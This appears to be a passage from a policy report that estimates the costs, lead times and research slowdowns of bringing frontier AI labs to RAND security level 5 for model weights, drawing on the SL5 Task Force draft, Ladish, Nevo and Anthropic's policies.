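RAND based its benchmarks mainly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, which would have to pay for the measures. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or culture, including how much harm to expect. Any estimate of the cost of level 5 therefore depends on whose list of measures it uses.

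### A standard built around long lead times

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from frontier labs, published its first draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's catalog of security controls, with 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and personnel security. The draft covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead. Most of the other controls will come from existing government standards for classified cloud systems, so a lab would need far more than 43.

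The task force wants level 5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, with labs able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues argue that buildings, hardware and trained staff can't be added that quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a shielded building takes three years and a new chip feature takes four. A lab that wants both ready by January 2029 must get a chip maker to agree to the feature by January 2025 and start the building by January 2026.

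The building is hard to change afterward because its walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken barrier, usually without windows. Under the draft, radio shielding should also be part of the design from the start as far as possible. Chips need features that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so a lab that requests them after a chip's design is finished has to wait for a later generation of chips.

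The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes at least nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, and practice won't reduce that number much.

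Other parts of the design are meant to reduce friction. The most sensitive area, which holds the weights, runs only tested and signed code, and nobody may program interactively there. A larger network outside this area is also cut off from the internet, but researchers and AI models can run experimental code there in confined environments without a full human review. Applying the strictest rules everywhere would slow a lab much more.

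The draft also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the inner area. At 10 kilobytes per second, for example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about three years, even if every other defense failed. But that rate would also allow only about 2,500 tokens of text per second, enough for perhaps a few dozen customers at once. Such a limit suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for internal research, which is the use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could run models for users at all under level 5.

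The draft requires labs to screen all incoming data for content meant to corrupt or manipulate their models. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this reliably against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance network link between sites can be secured against attack by a state.

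The requirement has also grown since 2024. RAND considered only the theft of weights, while the draft also covers sabotage, research secrets, and model inputs and outputs. Future versions will probably add protection against misaligned models inside the lab. A company that started work on RAND's list in 2024 would already have more to do, although the level keeps the same name and assumes the same attacker.

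### Estimates of money and lost time

The boldest published figure comes from Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that this wasn't a well-calibrated estimate. That would be a 50 percent overhead on the company's other spending.

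| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A third of an AI company's budget | Ladish | Personal guess |
| Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | Nevo | Rough size, without a breakdown |
| Up to five years of research and development | Ladish, citing RAND's early work | Expert judgment |
| Six months to activate level 5 | Thiergart and colleagues | Target, assuming years of preparation |

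Ladish's estimate of the share may be out of date, because labs' budgets have grown enormously since early 2024. A lab needs to spend more on shielded racks and network encryption devices as it adds computers, but its spending on background checks and guards doesn't grow in the same proportion. The share could therefore have fallen considerably without any improvement in security practices.

A large data center costs billions of dollars even with ordinary security, so Nevo's figure doesn't measure overhead. If an ordinary data center costs $20 billion and a level 5 version costs $25 billion, the overhead is $5 billion, or 25 percent. Estimating the actual overhead would require pricing the same data center with and without the level 5 measures, and neither Nevo nor Ladish presents such a calculation.

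Estimates of lost research speed are even less precise. RAND expects level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels would, but doesn't give a percentage. The closest thing to a measurement covers only the slowdown from training models on chips with confidential computing. It leaves out the time researchers would spend waiting for approvals or working without a colleague's results.

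Even a moderate slowdown could matter more than the money. A lab that works at 80 percent of its normal speed for two years ends up almost five months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival five months ahead would need about a third less computing power for the same result. This estimate overstates the damage if the slower lab can learn from published research, but it shows why labs worry about security measures that slow their work.

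Protecting research ideas would probably slow a lab more than protecting weights. An idea can leak in a conversation or from a glance at a screen, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures such as isolated offices for separate teams and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They suggest that a lab could reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Tight restrictions on weights might hinder safety researchers as much as anyone, since many of their experiments require broad access to the newest model.

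### Preparing early or building in a hurry

Some specialists expect level 5 to burden research heavily, most of all if a lab has to introduce it in an emergency. The lab would have to quickly adapt buildings and software designed for open collaboration. Researchers would not know which tools would stop working until they lost them. The lab might replace outside software with its own versions, which could contain more undiscovered flaws because fewer people had used them. It would also have little time to negotiate prices or test alternatives.

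Those who favor early preparation mostly accept this description. They argue that much of the burden comes from haste and unsuitable designs, and that a lab can avoid that part. Thiergart wants much simpler software and equipment for training AI, because every extra component gives attackers another opening. A simpler system would also give engineers less to inspect and monitor. The draft's separation of experiments from weights is another purpose-built design that saves time.

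Nevo's proposal applies the same idea to the whole country. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help labs audit their code, and DARPA would fund tools for proving and rewriting software. Government agencies would also release protections against hardware tampering that they have not yet shared. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them.

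The government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. Staff could practice there, and engineers could correct the design before anyone paid for a full-scale data center. The sprint's early learning would therefore happen where mistakes cost the least. In the meantime, the pilot sites could also house models that turned out to need emergency protection.

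Preparing for level 5 costs money even if a lab never implements it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab can spend $2 billion now on design, staff and a suitable building, and then $6 billion to reach level 5 when it needs to. Without preparation, reaching level 5 in an emergency costs $12 billion. Preparing saves $4 billion if the emergency comes and wastes $2 billion if it doesn't, so on money alone it is worthwhile if the chance of needing level 5 is above one in three. The threshold would be lower if the lab also counted the risk of theft while catching up unprepared.

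A lab that starts early also risks building to requirements that later change. Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine the standard significantly and say that new evidence may change the requirements. If later versions demanded different shielding or chip features, some early spending would be wasted. Thicker walls and vetted staff should stay useful under almost any revision, but a security system built around one generation of chips may not. The evidence is therefore strongest that early preparation shortens the time to reach level 5. Whether it also lowers the total cost depends on how much the requirements change before a lab needs them.

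The task force's own schedule suggests there is little time. In May 2025 Thiergart thought the main infrastructure effort had to happen within one to two years and that the field was already about three years late. The Institute for Security and Technology, where the task force is based, thinks that without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches level 5.

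### What the labs say they can reach

Anthropic has said the most publicly about how much security it can manage. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure, and the statement covers filters on the model's answers as well as security. It also warned that higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view of security level 5 as an example.

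This was roughly what an Anthropic research leader had expected. *The Checklist* (2024) described the next level, ASL-4, as about the most the company could implement without heavily interfering with research and deployment. Anthropic never fully defined that level, so it isn't clear how it would have compared with RAND's level 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research, but the company doesn't promise to meet that standard unless its competitors do. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims for level 5 at labs at about the same stage of automation. Level 5 calls for twice as many independent layers of security as level 4, so the choice between these recommendations could affect the cost more than any plausible learning rate.

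Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, gives Anthropic's reason for changing the policy: a developer that bears the burden alone may fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. This supports Nevo's argument that competition discourages investment in security, though a company also has an interest in saying that a stricter promise would put it at a disadvantage.

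Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by April 2026 the company had chosen and begun two "moonshot" security projects, as it had committed to do. Anthropic's policy describes such projects as a search for ambitious, possibly unconventional protection against the best-resourced attackers. They could produce a cheaper way to reach level 5, but they also suggest that Anthropic doesn't think existing methods are good enough.

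Other labs had promised less when Nevo wrote the sprint proposal. Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism contained no commitment to specific security measures.

Outside reviews suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are still far from level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same reviews as placing both companies below level 3.

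These ratings have barely changed in almost three years. In February 2024 Ladish put most labs between levels 2 and 3, about the same as Thiergart's estimate in May 2025. Labs were investing in security in the meantime. Anthropic's security team, for example, grew from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and the company planned to double it. The ratings are all informal or secondhand and come from different people, but so little change is what one would expect if attackers were improving about as fast as the labs, or if the labs were adding computers and staff faster than they could secure them.

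### Who should impose the burden

If competition is the obstacle to high security, a rule that applied to every lab could make it more affordable without lowering its cost. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI developers by studying seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
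|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards with government inspections | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgments based on case studies and interviews, without cost figures. They give no reason to think that choosing the right regulator would provide high security with little burden. Only the first approach aims to defend against states, and it is also the most burdensome. But under mandatory standards, a lab's American competitors would bear a similar burden, so a lab that lost 10 percent of its speed wouldn't necessarily fall behind them, though it could still fall behind foreign labs.

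The government could instead pay for part of the work. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale data centers and run them through partnerships, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. This would lower the labs' bills by moving costs to taxpayers, and the drop in the labs' accounts could easily be mistaken for savings from learning.

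### Inherited experience

Labs wouldn't have to learn everything themselves. The draft standard borrows its building rules from those for rooms that hold the most sensitive US intelligence, so contractors who have built such rooms already know much of the work. Network encryption devices and entrance vestibules are existing products. People can also bring experience from other organizations. The draft's contributors include a former cybersecurity director of the NSA and a former security chief of Google Cloud.

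The draft may also spare labs some of the start-up delays of military accreditation, because it lets a lab's chief security officer approve a site and replaces government clearances with the lab's own vetting. This saves time partly by giving up an independent check, and a lab that later wanted to handle classified work would probably still need official approval.

Other government methods fit AI labs badly. Many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and Thiergart doubts that labs could replace them or persuade their engineers to move to a remote site in the desert. Thiergart also doubts there is time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States. Labs would have to find substitutes, such as closer monitoring of staff and more thorough inspection of imported equipment. Nevo points to nuclear regulation as a precedent for changing employment law to allow stricter screening,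 and labs might be able to follow that model even where they can't use the clearance system.

There is little existing experience with the parts of security specific to AI. Defense contractors haven't had to keep terabytes of weights secret while thousands of chips use them, or to screen training data for hidden attacks. Chip makers and cloud providers could spread the cost of new hardware protections over many customers, but only if customers besides frontier labs want them. Features that only a level 5 site needs, such as strong resistance to physical attack, would have few buyers and so few chances to get cheaper. A shared pilot site would help most with these features, because several labs could learn from the same mistakes.
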